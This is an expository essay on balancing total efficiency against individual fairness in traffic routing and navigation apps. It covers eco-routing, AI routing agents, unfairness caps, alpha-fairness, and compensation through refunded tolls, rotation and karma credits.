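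The collective loss from serving the person who asked may be modest in practice. *Travelers' Compliance With Social Routing Advice* estimated that drivers on one large real network would save 3.6 per cent of total travel time if they all followed advice designed for the common good.

### Cleaner trips and a dirtier city

Advice that serves each driver can also defeat an environmental goal. Since 2021, Google Maps has by default favoured routes that reduce the driver's own carbon dioxide emissions, a practice known as eco-routing. *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance*, a University of Minnesota project led by the transport engineer Michael Levin, explains how this could raise total emissions. Choosing a route this way ignores the extra fuel that other drivers burn as a result. When many drivers do it, they change where congestion forms, and cars emit more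 per mile in heavy traffic.

In an invented example, 1,000 drivers choose between a city street and a longer motorway. Each car on the motorway emits 2.1 kilograms and takes 30 minutes. Each car on the street emits 1 + x kilograms and takes 20 + 20x minutes, where x is the share of drivers who use the street.

- If everyone minimises travel time, half take each road and every trip lasts 30 minutes. Street drivers emit 1.5 kilograms each and motorway drivers 2.1, for a total of 1,800.
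- If everyone minimises their own emissions, they all take the street, because even when full it costs each driver only 2 kilograms. The total rises to 2,000 kilograms and every trip now takes 40 minutes.

The remedy is to compare the roads by how much one more car adds to the total, as in Pigou's case, but in kilograms instead of minutes. On the full street, one more car emits 2 kilograms and makes the others emit about 1 more in total, so it adds about 3 kilograms, against 2.1 on the motorway. An app that compared those figures would send 550 drivers down the street and bring total emissions to just under 1,800 kilograms. The Minnesota project takes this approach. The hard part is predicting, quickly enough for live navigation, how one driver's route will affect congestion for the rest.

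Simulation results differ on how often the problem arises in real cities. Cotta Antúnez and Levin (2022), in *How Does Eco-Routing Affect Total System Emissions?*, found that individual eco-routing increased emissions on some city networks. The University of Minnesota's *Reducing emissions and increasing efficiency through vehicle design, connectivity, and routing* lists Chicago and Barcelona among the places where simulations showed this increase. It also reports that Levin's system-wide method cut emissions by 6 to 13 per cent in a simulation of Bologna. *Multi-Level Taxonomy and Critical Review of Eco-Routing Methods* (2019) describes an earlier study in which eco-routing could raise emissions but cut them by 9 per cent when traffic was moderate and every car took part.

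Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth*, reached a more favourable result for six US cities. They assumed that all drivers gave their own carbon emissions nine times as much weight as their own travel time. For 2025, total emissions fell by between 2.5 per cent in Denver and 8.4 per cent in San Francisco. Drivers took shorter routes, which in this model reduced emissions by more than slower traffic increased them. Average travel time rose in every city, by 13.6 per cent in San Francisco. Individual eco-routing can therefore lower a city's emissions, but an app company cannot assume that it will.

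It also matters why the driver chose the greener route. A driver who wants to save fuel gets what they asked for even if the city's emissions rise, but one who wants to help the climate is better served by the route that lowers the city's total emissions, even if their own car burns a little more fuel.

### Cars that protect their passengers

People often approve of systems that serve the collective but want their own to be loyal to them. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) documented this in six online surveys of US residents about self-driving cars that would have to choose between killing pedestrians and killing their own passengers. In the first survey, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

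But participants who imagined riding with a family member gave a median likelihood of 50 out of 100 for buying a car that always protected its passengers, and 19 for one that minimised deaths. They also disliked the idea of the government deciding whom a car should protect. The median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the law required to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that, by delaying a safer technology, such a law might cause more deaths than it prevented, though they added that opinion was at an early stage and could change.

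Later work supports the first half of this result more clearly than the second. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) reported mostly utilitarian choices from people driving virtual cars, but a choice in a simulator is weak evidence of which car someone would buy. The trials in Helsinki and Amsterdam were closer to ordinary routing and showed a similar gap between what drivers endorsed in a survey and what they did on the road. Only minutes were at stake, though, and about half the drivers still complied.

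### Loyal agents under public rules

The best reply to the charge of waste is to divide the work. A lawyer can fight for one client because the court's rules protect everyone else. In the same way, a navigation app could serve each driver while the city looked after the collective interest through closures, speed limits and tolls. Closing Braess's link helps every driver without any app having to mislead its user. In the detour example, a toll worth 15 minutes on the direct road would make the two routes equally attractive once 250 drivers had moved.

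This arrangement meets all four arguments for loyalty. The app does what drivers were promised, drivers can see the rule, they cannot avoid it by switching apps, and a public body answers for it. The city may not need to track individuals. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025) proposes prices that adjust to overall traffic and guide self-interested drivers to the system optimum, even when groups of drivers differ in how much they mind delay.

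However, public rules can be crude. Braess's link is useful in light traffic, so closing it permanently would lengthen trips at quiet times. A toll still puts 250 people on the detour, probably those least able to pay. The division of labour gives the decision to someone entitled to make it, but the city still has to choose whom to burden.

### When every traveller has an AI agent

The argument so far assumes that a loyal agent will at least find its user a good route. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested this in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, with 50 AI agents each choosing between two identical roads for one commuter. Trips take 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and up to 100 if they all choose the same road. An even split is both the user equilibrium, since nobody gains by switching, and the system optimum. Individual and collective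 interests therefore do not conflict here, so any waste must come from the agents' own choices.

The agents all ran the same small GPT model. With no traffic report, nearly all of them switched roads every morning, and the average trip took 96 minutes. Reports of the previous day's travel times cut the average to 71 minutes, and a tip naming the emptier road cut it to 64. When Ezaki and colleagues added a sentence warning that other drivers might follow the tip, about 96 per cent of the agents crowded onto the road the tip didn't name and stayed there, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but they rarely did, so they failed the people they were acting for as well as the group.

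Human groups averaged about 62 minutes with the same warning. Some people regularly followed the tip and others regularly avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced, but nearly all the agents reacted the same way. When 5 people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. If real assistants behaved this way, people who let an assistant choose their road would travel for longer than people who chose for themselves.

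The result varies by model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the original model was allowed to reason before choosing, its average with the warning fell to 70–75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, averaged about 90 minutes at its default setting with or without the warning, so newer models do not necessarily avoid the problem.

Training agents on the road may not solve it either. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated self-driving cars that learned to choose routes at the same time. Even in very simple cases, the cars often failed to settle on the best solution or needed long training to reach it, and human drivers could face longer trips during that training. Central control helped in some cases, but it would require passengers to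 reveal their destinations.

Agents might do better if they received different information or made agreements with each other. In groups of 20, Ezaki and colleagues gave the warning to 5 agents and travel-time reports to the other 15, and the average fell to 65 minutes, compared with 71 when all 20 received the reports. *AI loyalty* (2020) suggests that loyal assistants could help their users coordinate with others who share their interests. In the detour example, agents could agree to take turns on the long road, which would leave every user better off over time. A loyal agent has good reason to accept that deal, but also to break it when its own user's turn comes, so the agreement would need enforcement.

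## The case for capping what any one person can lose

Minimising the total burden puts no limit on what one driver may lose, and serving each user separately gives up savings the whole city could have had. A cap is a compromise in which the coordinator lowers the total as far as it can without pushing anyone's burden above a set limit.

### The person with the strongest complaint

The moral case for a cap draws mainly on T. M. Scanlon, who devised the transmitter-room example. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if rules that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People may object to a rule only on their own behalf, so many small objections do not add up to a large one. In a simple version of the theory, the complaint model, the right plan is the one that minimizes the strongest complaint any one person has against it, so a city must be able to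 justify its plan to the person with the most to complain about.

In the detour example, each diverted driver can complain of losing 10 minutes. If the coordinator diverts nobody, anyone else can complain of missing at most a 5-minute saving. Each diverted driver's complaint is larger, so the plan fails, even if a million people would gain from it.

The standard objection to the model is that one modest complaint can block large gains for many people. In the detour example, it blocks every plan that would reduce total travel time. Diverting more cars saves more time for each driver who stays on the direct road, but that saving matches the 10 minutes each diverted driver loses only when 500 drivers take the detour, at which point the total gains and losses cancel out. Stranger still, the model ranks diverting 600 drivers above diverting nobody. The other 400 would save 12 minutes each, which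 is more than any diverted driver loses, although most people would be worse off and total travel time would rise by 1,200 minutes.

One reply is that the strength of a person's complaint depends on how badly off they end up as well as how much they lose. On this view, someone facing a 30-minute trip has a stronger complaint than someone left with a 20-minute one. This rules out diverting 600 drivers, but it also strengthens the case against diverting anyone.

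Scanlon allowed numbers to break ties. If a rescuer can save either one stranger or two, each of the three has an equally strong claim, and ignoring the second person in the pair would treat that person's life as if it made no difference. Other philosophers, including Alex Voorhoeve, also let smaller complaints add up, as long as they are comparable to the strongest one. Five minutes is half of ten, so on this view the 750 drivers' savings can reasonably outweigh the 250 drivers' losses.

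The same view leads to a different answer if the detour takes 39 minutes. A coordinator minimising total travel time would still divert 25 drivers. Each would lose 19 minutes so that 975 others could each save half a minute, for a net saving of 12.5 minutes. Half a minute is not comparable to 19, so the 25 can reasonably object. Both answers fit common sense, but the view depends on a line between comparable and trivial complaints, and nobody has found a principled way to draw it.

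A cap turns this idea into a rule that software can follow. The coordinator still counts every loss towards the total, but it may not impose a loss above the limit on anyone. The mathematics doesn't determine the limit, which is one reason to let the people affected set it. A city would also need exceptions, since a strict cap could stop a coordinator from clearing a road for an ambulance.

There is also a practical case for a cap, since few drivers follow advice that makes them give up too much. Jahn and colleagues quote a 1992 proposal to optimise "global and community criteria with individual needs as constraints". Without such constraints, proposals can go unused, as has happened in aviation. According to Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, researchers have proposed many ways to cut the cost of flight delays dramatically, but most remain unused, ostensibly for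 reasons of fairness, because some airlines might end up worse off than they are now.

### Three measures of unfairness

A diverted driver can compare the trip with what it would have been at equilibrium or with other people's trips today. Researchers use three ratios, each of which compares people making the same trip:

- Loaded unfairness = longest travel time ÷ shortest travel time. In the detour example, this is 30 ÷ 15 = 2.
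- Equilibrium unfairness = longest travel time ÷ travel time at user equilibrium, or 30 ÷ 20 = 1.5.
- Average unfairness = average travel time ÷ shortest travel time, or 18.75 ÷ 15 = 1.25.

For a whole city, the coordinator calculates the ratio for every pair of origin and destination and reports the highest.

Jahn and colleagues thought that loaded unfairness mattered more to drivers than equilibrium unfairness, because drivers can see how long others take but rarely know how long they would have taken at equilibrium. The complaint model favors equilibrium unfairness, because a complaint depends on how much worse off a plan leaves someone than the alternative would. The two measures give different results in Braess's case. At the optimum, 500 drivers take 45 minutes and 3,500 take 67.5, so loaded unfairness is 1.5. But everyone would have taken 80 minutes at equilibrium, so equilibrium unfairness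 is only 0.84. The slower drivers have reason to envy the faster ones, even though they would be worse off at equilibrium.

Su and colleagues, who proposed average unfairness, proved that all three ratios have the same worst case at the system optimum. It equals the steepness of the travel-time functions, which compares the total time that one more car adds to a road with the time that the car itself spends there. If a road takes t(x) minutes with x cars on it, and t′(x) is the rate at which that time rises, steepness is the highest value of

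(t(x) + x·t′(x)) ÷ t(x).

On the direct road, one more car adds 40x minutes to the total travel time, and its driver spends 20x of them, so the steepness is 2. If travel time grows as the pth power of traffic, the steepness is p + 1. It is at most p + 1 for any polynomial of degree p with no negative coefficients, so the limit is 2 for straight lines and 5 for the fourth-power formula that planners use.

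The earlier argument about straight-line delays also applies to other curves. Moving a car onto a fast route adds to everyone's total travel time by at most the steepness multiplied by that route's travel time. If the car's slow trip took longer than that, moving it would lower the total.

Real roads usually stay well below the limit, because much of any trip's duration is the time it would take on an empty road. In the usual version of the fourth-power formula, traffic at a road's rated capacity adds 15 per cent to that empty-road time, and the ratio in the steepness formula is about 1.5. The ratio reaches 3.8 at twice the rated capacity and approaches 5 only in extreme congestion.

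A shared worst case does not make the measures interchangeable. Changing the length of the detour, while the coordinator keeps minimising the total, gives very different results:

| Detour (minutes) | Drivers sent on it | Direct road (minutes) | Loaded unfairness | Equilibrium unfairness | Average unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 950 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.95 |
| 20 | 500 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
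| 30 | 250 | 15 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 39 | 25 | 19.5 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.03 |

Loaded unfairness is the same for every detour length. Average unfairness is highest with the 2-minute detour, where nobody loses anything compared with equilibrium, and lowest with the 39-minute detour, where 25 people lose 19 minutes each for almost no benefit. Only equilibrium unfairness singles out the 39-minute detour, which is the unacceptable case under Scanlon's argument.

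### Finding the best plan under a cap

In 2002, Jahn and colleagues introduced the constrained system optimum, the plan with the lowest total travel time that keeps unfairness below a chosen cap. Capping actual travel times was difficult because those times depend on the plan being computed. The researchers instead gave each route a fixed length, allowed only routes within a set percentage of the shortest, and minimised total travel time over those routes.

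The choice of fixed length mattered. In a model of Berlin's Neukölln district, using travel times on empty roads made total travel time higher than at the user equilibrium for any cap below 1.4, because there were too few permitted routes to spread the traffic. Using travel times at equilibrium worked much better, because every equilibrium route then meets the cap, so the best permitted plan can't be worse than the equilibrium. *Efficiency and Fairness of System-Optimal Routing with User Constraints* (Schulz, 2006) supported this choice with a theoretical analysis.

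With a cap of 1.02 on that measure, total travel time in Neukölln fell from 2,903 units at equilibrium to 2,732, compared with 2,653 at the unconstrained optimum. The capped plan kept about two-thirds of the possible saving. Under it, 0.3 per cent of drivers travelled at least 10 per cent longer than at equilibrium, compared with 4.6 per cent at the unconstrained optimum.

However, the cap applied to fixed lengths, and actual trips varied by far more than 2 per cent. For 99 per cent of Neukölln's drivers, loaded unfairness was at most 1.30, compared with 1.56 at the unconstrained optimum. In Friedrichshain, another Berlin district, the same cap gave a figure of 1.65. A city that promised residents a 2 per cent limit on this basis would mislead them.

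Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment*, addressed this by checking actual travel times. Their method blends the equilibrium with the optimum:

1. Choose a weight w between 0 and 1.
2. Calculate the traffic pattern that would result if drivers compared routes by their own travel time plus w times the delay they add for others. A weight of 0 gives the user equilibrium, and a weight of 1 gives the system optimum.
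3. Record the total travel time and the unfairness of that pattern.
4. Repeat for other weights, for example in steps of 0.01, and keep the pattern with the lowest total among those that meet the cap.

In the detour example, nobody takes the detour until w passes 0.5. Up to that point, even with every driver on the direct road, its travel time plus the fraction w of the delay each driver causes comes to no more than 30 minutes. At w = 0.75, about 143 drivers take the detour and the direct road takes 17.1 minutes, which gives a loaded unfairness of 1.75. At w = 1, 250 drivers take the detour. A toll can produce any of these patterns by charging drivers for the fraction w of the delay they cause. The toll would be worth about 12.9 minutes at w = 0.75, compared with 15 at w = 1.

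Jalota and colleagues proved that a weight of at most (cap − 1) ÷ p always meets the cap when travel times are polynomials of degree p. They also proved that some weight gives the best capped plan on any two-road network, and that total travel time never exceeds its equilibrium level on any network. For fourth-power delays and a cap of 1.2, the largest weight guaranteed to meet the cap is only 0.05, which is very cautious because the unfairness they measured was far below the guaranteed limit. Testing each weight is still necessary, because a tiny increase can bring a much slower route into use and make unfairness jump.

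On six standard test networks, including Anaheim and three Berlin districts, the method took less than half a second per run, while Jahn and colleagues' method took 18 to 74 seconds. It also gave lower total travel times for most levels of unfairness. Jalota and colleagues report that it could halve unfairness while adding at most 2 per cent to total travel time. They presumably mean halving the part of the unfairness ratio above 1, since the ratio cannot fall below 1.

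Whether 2 per cent is small depends on how much coordination can save. On the Sioux Falls test network, Jahn and colleagues found that the equilibrium total was only 3.5 per cent above the optimum, so giving up 2 per cent there would lose more than half the benefit.

### The same cap on a different measure

Suppose a city sets a cap of 1.1 in the detour example. If the cap applies to loaded unfairness, the coordinator cannot divert anyone, because the direct road takes at most 20 minutes and even the first driver on the detour would travel at least 1.5 times as long as the others. A cap of 1.1 on equilibrium unfairness also rules out every detour, because a diverted driver's trip takes 1.5 times the equilibrium time. That ratio is the same however many drivers are diverted, so any cap on equilibrium unfairness permits either no detours or all 250.

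If the cap applies to average unfairness, the coordinator can divert about 136 drivers. The direct road then takes 17.3 minutes and the average trip 19.0, which keeps almost four-fifths of the possible saving. But each of the 136 still loses 10 minutes and takes 74 per cent longer than people on the direct road. A cap on the average limits how many drivers are diverted, but it doesn't limit how much each of them loses. Even if one driver in 1,000 had a trip ten times as long as everyone else's, average unfairness would be only 1.009.

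Su and colleagues defend the average because a single unusual trip can determine the worst-case ratio for an entire network, which is a real problem in a city with thousands of different trips. They also point out that average unfairness is the ratio a driver should expect before learning which route the coordinator will assign. This makes it a reasonable measure where drivers take turns with the detour, but a poor one where the same people always get it.

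In tests on four road networks, a cap on average unfairness gave a lower total travel time than the same cap on loaded unfairness at every point but one. This supports the average cap less than it appears to, because the average trip is never longer than the longest, so the same number is a looser limit on the average. A fairer test would compare plans that protect individual drivers equally well.

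Sometimes a coordinator can reduce unfairness without adding to total travel time. Su and colleagues describe two copies of Pigou's network placed end to end. With the times used earlier, each stretch has a direct road that takes 10 minutes at the optimum and a longer one that takes 20. If the same half of the drivers take the longer road both times, they spend 40 minutes and the others spend 20. If every driver takes one direct road and one longer road, they all spend 30. The traffic on every road is the same in both cases, so a coordinator that measures only traffic volumes couldn't tell them apart.

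### Giving more weight to the worst-off

Designers can build concern for the worst-off into the objective function instead of setting a cap. The strictest version is leximin, which first makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. In the detour example, an AI using leximin diverts nobody, because any detour raises the longest trip from 20 minutes to 30.

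Leximin can be just as restrictive when nobody has to lose. In Pigou's case, where the longer road takes 20 minutes, it diverts one driver, who still takes 20 minutes, while the other 999 take 19.98. Diverting another driver would save time for the remaining 998, but it would add about a second to the newly diverted driver's trip and leave two people at 20 minutes instead of one. Leximin therefore saves 20 minutes in total, out of a possible 5,000.

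Proportional fairness is more moderate. In *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, Cao, Ding and Granot (2023) define the proportionally fair plan as the one where, if you switched to any other possible plan, the percentage changes in people's benefits would add up to zero or less. Doubling one person's benefit counts as much as raising ten people's benefits by 10 per cent each. When any mixture of two possible plans is also possible, this is the plan that maximises the sum of the logarithms of everyone's benefits.

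Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, place these rules in a single family. If u is a person's benefit, the coordinator maximises the sum over everyone of

u^(1−α) ÷ (1 − α),

where α measures aversion to inequality. At α = 0, this is the plain total. At α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, logarithms take its place and the result is proportional fairness. As α grows without limit, the rule approaches one that puts the worst-off first. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (2024) uses the same family to let a company that manages many customers' electricity choose how much fairness it wants.

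Travel time is a burden, so applying the formula to roads requires assuming a value for each trip. Suppose each trip is worth 40 minutes of the driver's time. A 30-minute trip then leaves a benefit of 10 minutes, and a 20-minute trip leaves 20.

| α | Drivers sent on the detour | Direct road (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest total) | 250 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 178 | 16.4 |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 112 | 17.8 |
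| 2 or more | 0 | 20 |

These results depend heavily on the assumed value of a trip. If each trip is worth 100 minutes, proportional fairness diverts 216 drivers instead of 112, because losing 10 minutes is then a much smaller percentage of the benefit. A city could choose α in public and still change the outcome by adjusting that value.

### What fairness can cost

The price of fairness is the share of the highest possible total benefit that a fair rule gives up. In the detour example, if each trip is worth 40 minutes, leximin gives up 1,250 of the 21,250 possible minutes of benefit, or 5.9 per cent. If each trip is worth 100 minutes, the same 1,250 minutes are 1.5 per cent of the highest possible total.

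Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis worked out in 2011 how high the price could go for n people. They assumed that everyone could get the same maximum benefit if the system served them alone, and that any mixture of two possible outcomes was also possible. Under those conditions, the price is at most

- 1 − (2√n − 1) ÷ n for proportional fairness, and
- 1 − 4n ÷ (n + 1)² for the rule that puts the worst-off first.

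For two people, these limits are 8.6 and 11.1 per cent, and for 100 people they are 81 and 96 per cent. Cao and colleagues later lowered the two-person limit for proportional fairness to 6.7 per cent. They also found that the loss in total benefit can be highest when one person could benefit enormously and everyone else only slightly. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) suggests that the loss may be small when people's possible benefits are similar.

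The limits describe what could happen and do not forecast what will happen in a particular city. The assumption about mixtures also removes much of the conflict on roads. No plan can give everyone an 18.75-minute trip on a single morning, because each driver takes either the detour or the direct road, but drivers who took turns over many mornings could all average 18.75 minutes. The fairest plan would then also have the lowest total travel time, so the price of fairness would be zero.

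### What a ratio cap misses

The three unfairness measures compare only people with the same origin and destination. Jalota and colleagues built several small networks to show how this can hide a burden. In one, a large group of drivers has only one possible road. A group one-tenth the size can use that road or a separate one that is twice as slow. The plan with the lowest total travel time sends the whole smaller group down the slower road. All its members have equally long trips, so the plan gets a perfect score of 1. Comparing each trip with the fastest available route, whether or not anyone uses it, would reveal the problem.

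In another of their networks, low-income residents drive to a grocery store and high-income residents to an airport. Both groups start in the same place and cross the same part of the city. The optimum can send all the shoppers along a connecting road that takes 40 per cent longer than the one the airport traffic uses, and loaded unfairness is again 1. Jalota and colleagues stress that this result depends on an exact balance between the two groups, and that a small change in traffic would make the gap show up in the measure.

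A cap based on comparisons within one group can also shift a burden to people outside that group. In a third network, equalising travel times within one group nearly doubled them for another group that shared part of its route. With different roads and delays, the increase was at most 15 per cent. A coordinator that enforces a cap therefore also needs to check how it affects everyone else's trips.

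Ratios also ignore the length of a trip. Going from 2 minutes to 4 counts the same as going from 30 to 60, although many more people would complain about the second. A limit in minutes would avoid that but would allow very short trips to become several times longer, so a city could use both limits.

Finally, each ratio describes a single day. A plan that sends 250 drivers on the detour has the same unfairness ratio whether they are different people each morning or the same 250 all year.

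## The case for payments, credits and taking turns

A coordinator can keep the plan with the lowest total travel time and still leave no driver worse off. It can move money from the drivers who gain to those who lose, or give everyone a turn on the detour. Both methods actually compensate the losers, which the Kaldor-Hicks test does not require.

### A toll that goes back to the drivers

When 750 drivers use the direct road, a toll worth 15 minutes of a driver's time makes it no better for them than the 30-minute detour, so drivers' own choices produce the system optimum. Economists call this a marginal-cost toll because it equals the value of the delay that one more car causes everyone else.

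The toll raises 750 × 15 = 11,250 minutes' worth of money. If the city divides it equally among all 1,000 drivers, each receives 11.25 minutes' worth and ends up at 30 − 11.25 = 18.75, compared with 20 at equilibrium. The refund has to be the same whichever road a driver took, because refunding only those who paid the toll would cancel the toll's effect.

If the city keeps the money, every driver ends up at 30. The revenue is nine times the 1,250 minutes that better routing saves, so drivers have more at stake in what happens to the money than in the routing.

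That calculation assumes that everyone values time equally. If they don't, the 250 drivers who value time least take the detour. The marginal driver, who finds the two roads equally attractive, values time at v\* per minute. The detour takes 15 minutes longer, so the toll must equal 15v\*. A driver on the direct road who values time at v per minute saves 5 minutes compared with equilibrium, worth 5v, and comes out ahead only if 5v is more than 15v\*. Without a refund, the toll therefore benefits only drivers who value time at more than three times the marginal driver's rate.

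An equal refund of 11.25v\* reverses this. A driver on the detour loses 10v, which is at most 10v\*, and so gains at least 1.25v\*. A driver on the direct road gains 5v − 15v\* + 11.25v\*, which is also at least 1.25v\*. If the marginal driver values time at $20 an hour, the toll is $5 and the refund $3.75:

| Value of time (per hour) | Road | Net effect if the city keeps the toll | Net effect with an equal refund |
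|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | Detour | −$1.67 | +$2.08 |
| $20 | Either | −$3.33 | +$0.42 |
| $40 | Direct | −$1.67 | +$2.08 |
| $60 | Direct | $0 | +$3.75 |
| $90 | Direct | +$2.50 | +$6.25 |

Jalota and colleagues consider tolls for the system optimum of limited practical interest, because some people still travel much longer than others. The refund weakens that objection, since the people with longer trips also end up with more money.

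It's harder to decide who should share the refund. Paying only drivers rewards driving, but paying all residents makes each share smaller. In the detour example, once more than 125 non-drivers share the money, each driver's refund is worth less than the 10 minutes needed to break even. Yet the non-drivers may include people who live beside the detour and put up with the extra traffic.

The city could also pay drivers to take the detour. It would have to pay each of the 250 drivers 15 minutes' worth, which comes to three times what the plan saves. Covering only their 10-minute loss would still leave them worse off than drivers with a 15-minute trip. Wang and Peeta design payments of this kind in *Promoting Multidimensional Equity through Collaborative Routing using Incentive Mechanisms*. Nobody pays a charge, and nobody would prefer the route and payment offered to someone else making the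 same trip. If everyone values time equally, only a payment worth exactly 15 minutes meets the second condition in the detour example. Drivers may accept payments more easily than tolls, but somebody has to fund the payments. If the drivers do so through an equal levy, each is back to the equivalent of 18.75 minutes.

### One detour day in four

Taking turns needs no money. The coordinator divides the 1,000 drivers into four groups of 250 and sends a different group on the detour each day. Over four days, each driver has three 15-minute trips and one 30-minute trip, for an average of 18.75 minutes. Because the cycle lasts four days and the working week five, each driver's detour falls once on each weekday over four weeks.

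Rotation spreads detours more evenly than a daily lottery. Over 20 working days, a lottery would give the average driver five detours, but about one driver in ten would get eight or more.

Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025), in *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair*, extend this idea to whole cities. For each pair of origin and destination, their basic method works as follows:

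1. Calculate the system optimum, which fixes how many drivers each route should carry.
2. List the drivers and give each one a place on a route.
3. Every day, move each driver one place along the list. After as many days as there are drivers, everyone has had every place once, so their average travel times are equal.
4. Where the numbers of drivers on the routes share a common factor, move people that many places at a time. In the detour example, 250 and 750 share the factor 250, which shortens the cycle from 1,000 days to four.

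The traffic on each road is the same every day, so every day is a system optimum. But many cycles are long. Across 2,078 pairs of origin and destination in a model of Barcelona, the median cycle took 11 days, one in twenty took more than 90, and the longest took 777. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore also tested a simpler rule, which each day gives the fastest routes to the drivers who have lost the most time so far. It doesn't always produce exact equality, but after ten days only 7 per cent of the original inequity remained in Barcelona. Their measure of inequity squares each driver's gap from the average, so the typical gap was still about a quarter of its original size.

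Coordination could save only a modest amount of travel time. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate the saving in Barcelona at 670 vehicle-hours a day, or 3 per cent, although the totals they list for the city give about 488 hours, or 2.3 per cent. In four other test networks, coordination could save between 1 and 4 per cent.

These results assume that everyone obeys. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that penalties are optional because participants gain in the long run. But a driver in the detour example can take the three fast days and then refuse the slow one, saving almost 15 minutes. The temptation would usually be smaller in Barcelona, where the fastest and slowest routes differed by less than a minute for 80 per cent of the pairs.

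A deeper problem is that rotation shares a burden only among people making the same trip. For 17.5 per cent of the pairs in Barcelona, the average trip was slower at the system optimum than at equilibrium, so everyone making those trips would lose even if they took turns fairly. Hoffmann and colleagues propose a rule against such plans, but they have not found a practical way to compute a plan that follows it. Until someone does, a city that wants no losers needs compensation between neighbourhoods as well as turn-taking.

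### Credits that nobody can buy

A rota also doesn't account for urgency, so it can send a driver the long way on the morning of a job interview and down the direct road on a morning when they have nothing to do. Asking drivers how urgent each trip is won't fix this if they lose nothing by exaggerating, because everyone then has a reason to claim the highest urgency. If they all do, the coordinator can't tell which trips are urgent and might as well choose at random.

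Karma schemes make the answer costly without using money:

1. Everyone starts with the same number of credits, which they can't buy or sell.
2. Before a trip, each driver bids credits for a place on the faster route.
3. The highest bidders get the places and pay their bids.
4. At the end of the day, the scheme divides the credits it has collected equally among all the drivers.

Drivers earn credits by giving way. Suppose a place on the direct road in the detour example costs 4 credits. The 750 drivers who use it pay 3,000 credits, which are shared equally among all 1,000 drivers, so each gets 3. A day on the direct road therefore costs a net 1 credit and a day on the detour earns 3, so one detour pays for three trips on the direct road. That is the same ratio as in the rota, but each driver can choose which day to take the detour.

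The credits have no value outside the scheme. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) explains that people save them because they will want access again later. Someone who exaggerates their need today will have fewer credits to bid on a day when access matters more to them.

*CARMA* (Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues, 2022) simulated 9,000 commuters passing through a bottleneck with a fifth of its capacity set aside as a fast lane. When every commuter had both urgent and ordinary days, karma and the best possible toll on that lane each cut average queueing by about 20 per cent and the average cost of travel, weighted by urgency, by about 30 per cent.

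The two schemes differed when a fifth of commuters were richer and valued their time six times as highly as the others did. Under the toll, the richer group took the entire fast lane, while the rest queued for 37 minutes on average and were no better off than with no policy. Under karma, both groups used the fast lane in proportion to their numbers. This comparison is somewhat unfair to tolls, because the simulated toll returned nothing to drivers. An equal refund would have left the poorer group better off too, though still in the slow lane.

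The simulated commuters all bid in their own long-term interest. In an online experiment with 400 participants, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) found that real people are less careful (*Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*). Participants played in groups of 20 for 50 rounds, starting with 9 credits each. In every round, the software paired them at random and privately told each player how urgent the round was for them. The higher bidder in each pair scored points equal to that urgency and gave up the credits they had bid, which the group then shared.

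In 19 of the 20 groups, players scored up to 17 per cent more than they would have under random allocation. They fell well short of what perfect bidding would have achieved, mainly because they bid too much when little was at stake. The top 90 per cent of players did better than players of the same rank would have under random allocation, and the top 80 per cent did better than players of the same rank would have under strict turn-taking.

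The bottom tenth did worse than under random allocation. Most of them had stopped taking part, and the software bid zero for them each time. A city would have to expect the same from people who lack a smartphone or the time to think about bids. It could reduce the harm with an automatic bid based on each person's balance. Half the groups in the experiment could bid only nothing or half their credits, and they did about as well as groups that could bid freely.

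A karma scheme for roads would also favour some people over others, depending on how often their trips are urgent. In the simulations, people with rare but serious emergencies gained most, because they could save credits for them. Someone who has to be punctual every day has no less urgent days on which to earn credits. Simulated commuters whose trips were always urgent still gained, but less than the others.

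American food banks already use a similar scheme. They bid for donated food with a currency called shares, and the system redistributes the spent shares at the end of each day. *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (2026) proposes credits for reallocating air traffic slots, where real-money payments may be impractical. In both cases, the bidders are organisations that take part regularly and have staff to manage their bids, which makes them easier to organise than commuters.

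### Paying for the harm one causes to others

A coordinator that can charge money can set payments so that each person does best by reporting honestly, even for a single trip. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, named after the three economists who developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, does this with two rules. The coordinator chooses the plan with the highest total reported value, and each person pays the amount by which their presence reduces the value everyone else gets.

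Suppose three drivers want two places on a fast road. Ana reports that a place is worth $9 to her, Ben reports $6 and Cora $4. The coordinator gives the places to Ana and Ben. Without Ana, Ben and Cora would have had the places, worth $10 to them in total. With Ana there, only Ben gets a place, worth $6, so Ana pays the $4 difference. Ben's presence reduces the value to Ana and Cora from $13 to $9, so he also pays $4, while Cora pays nothing.

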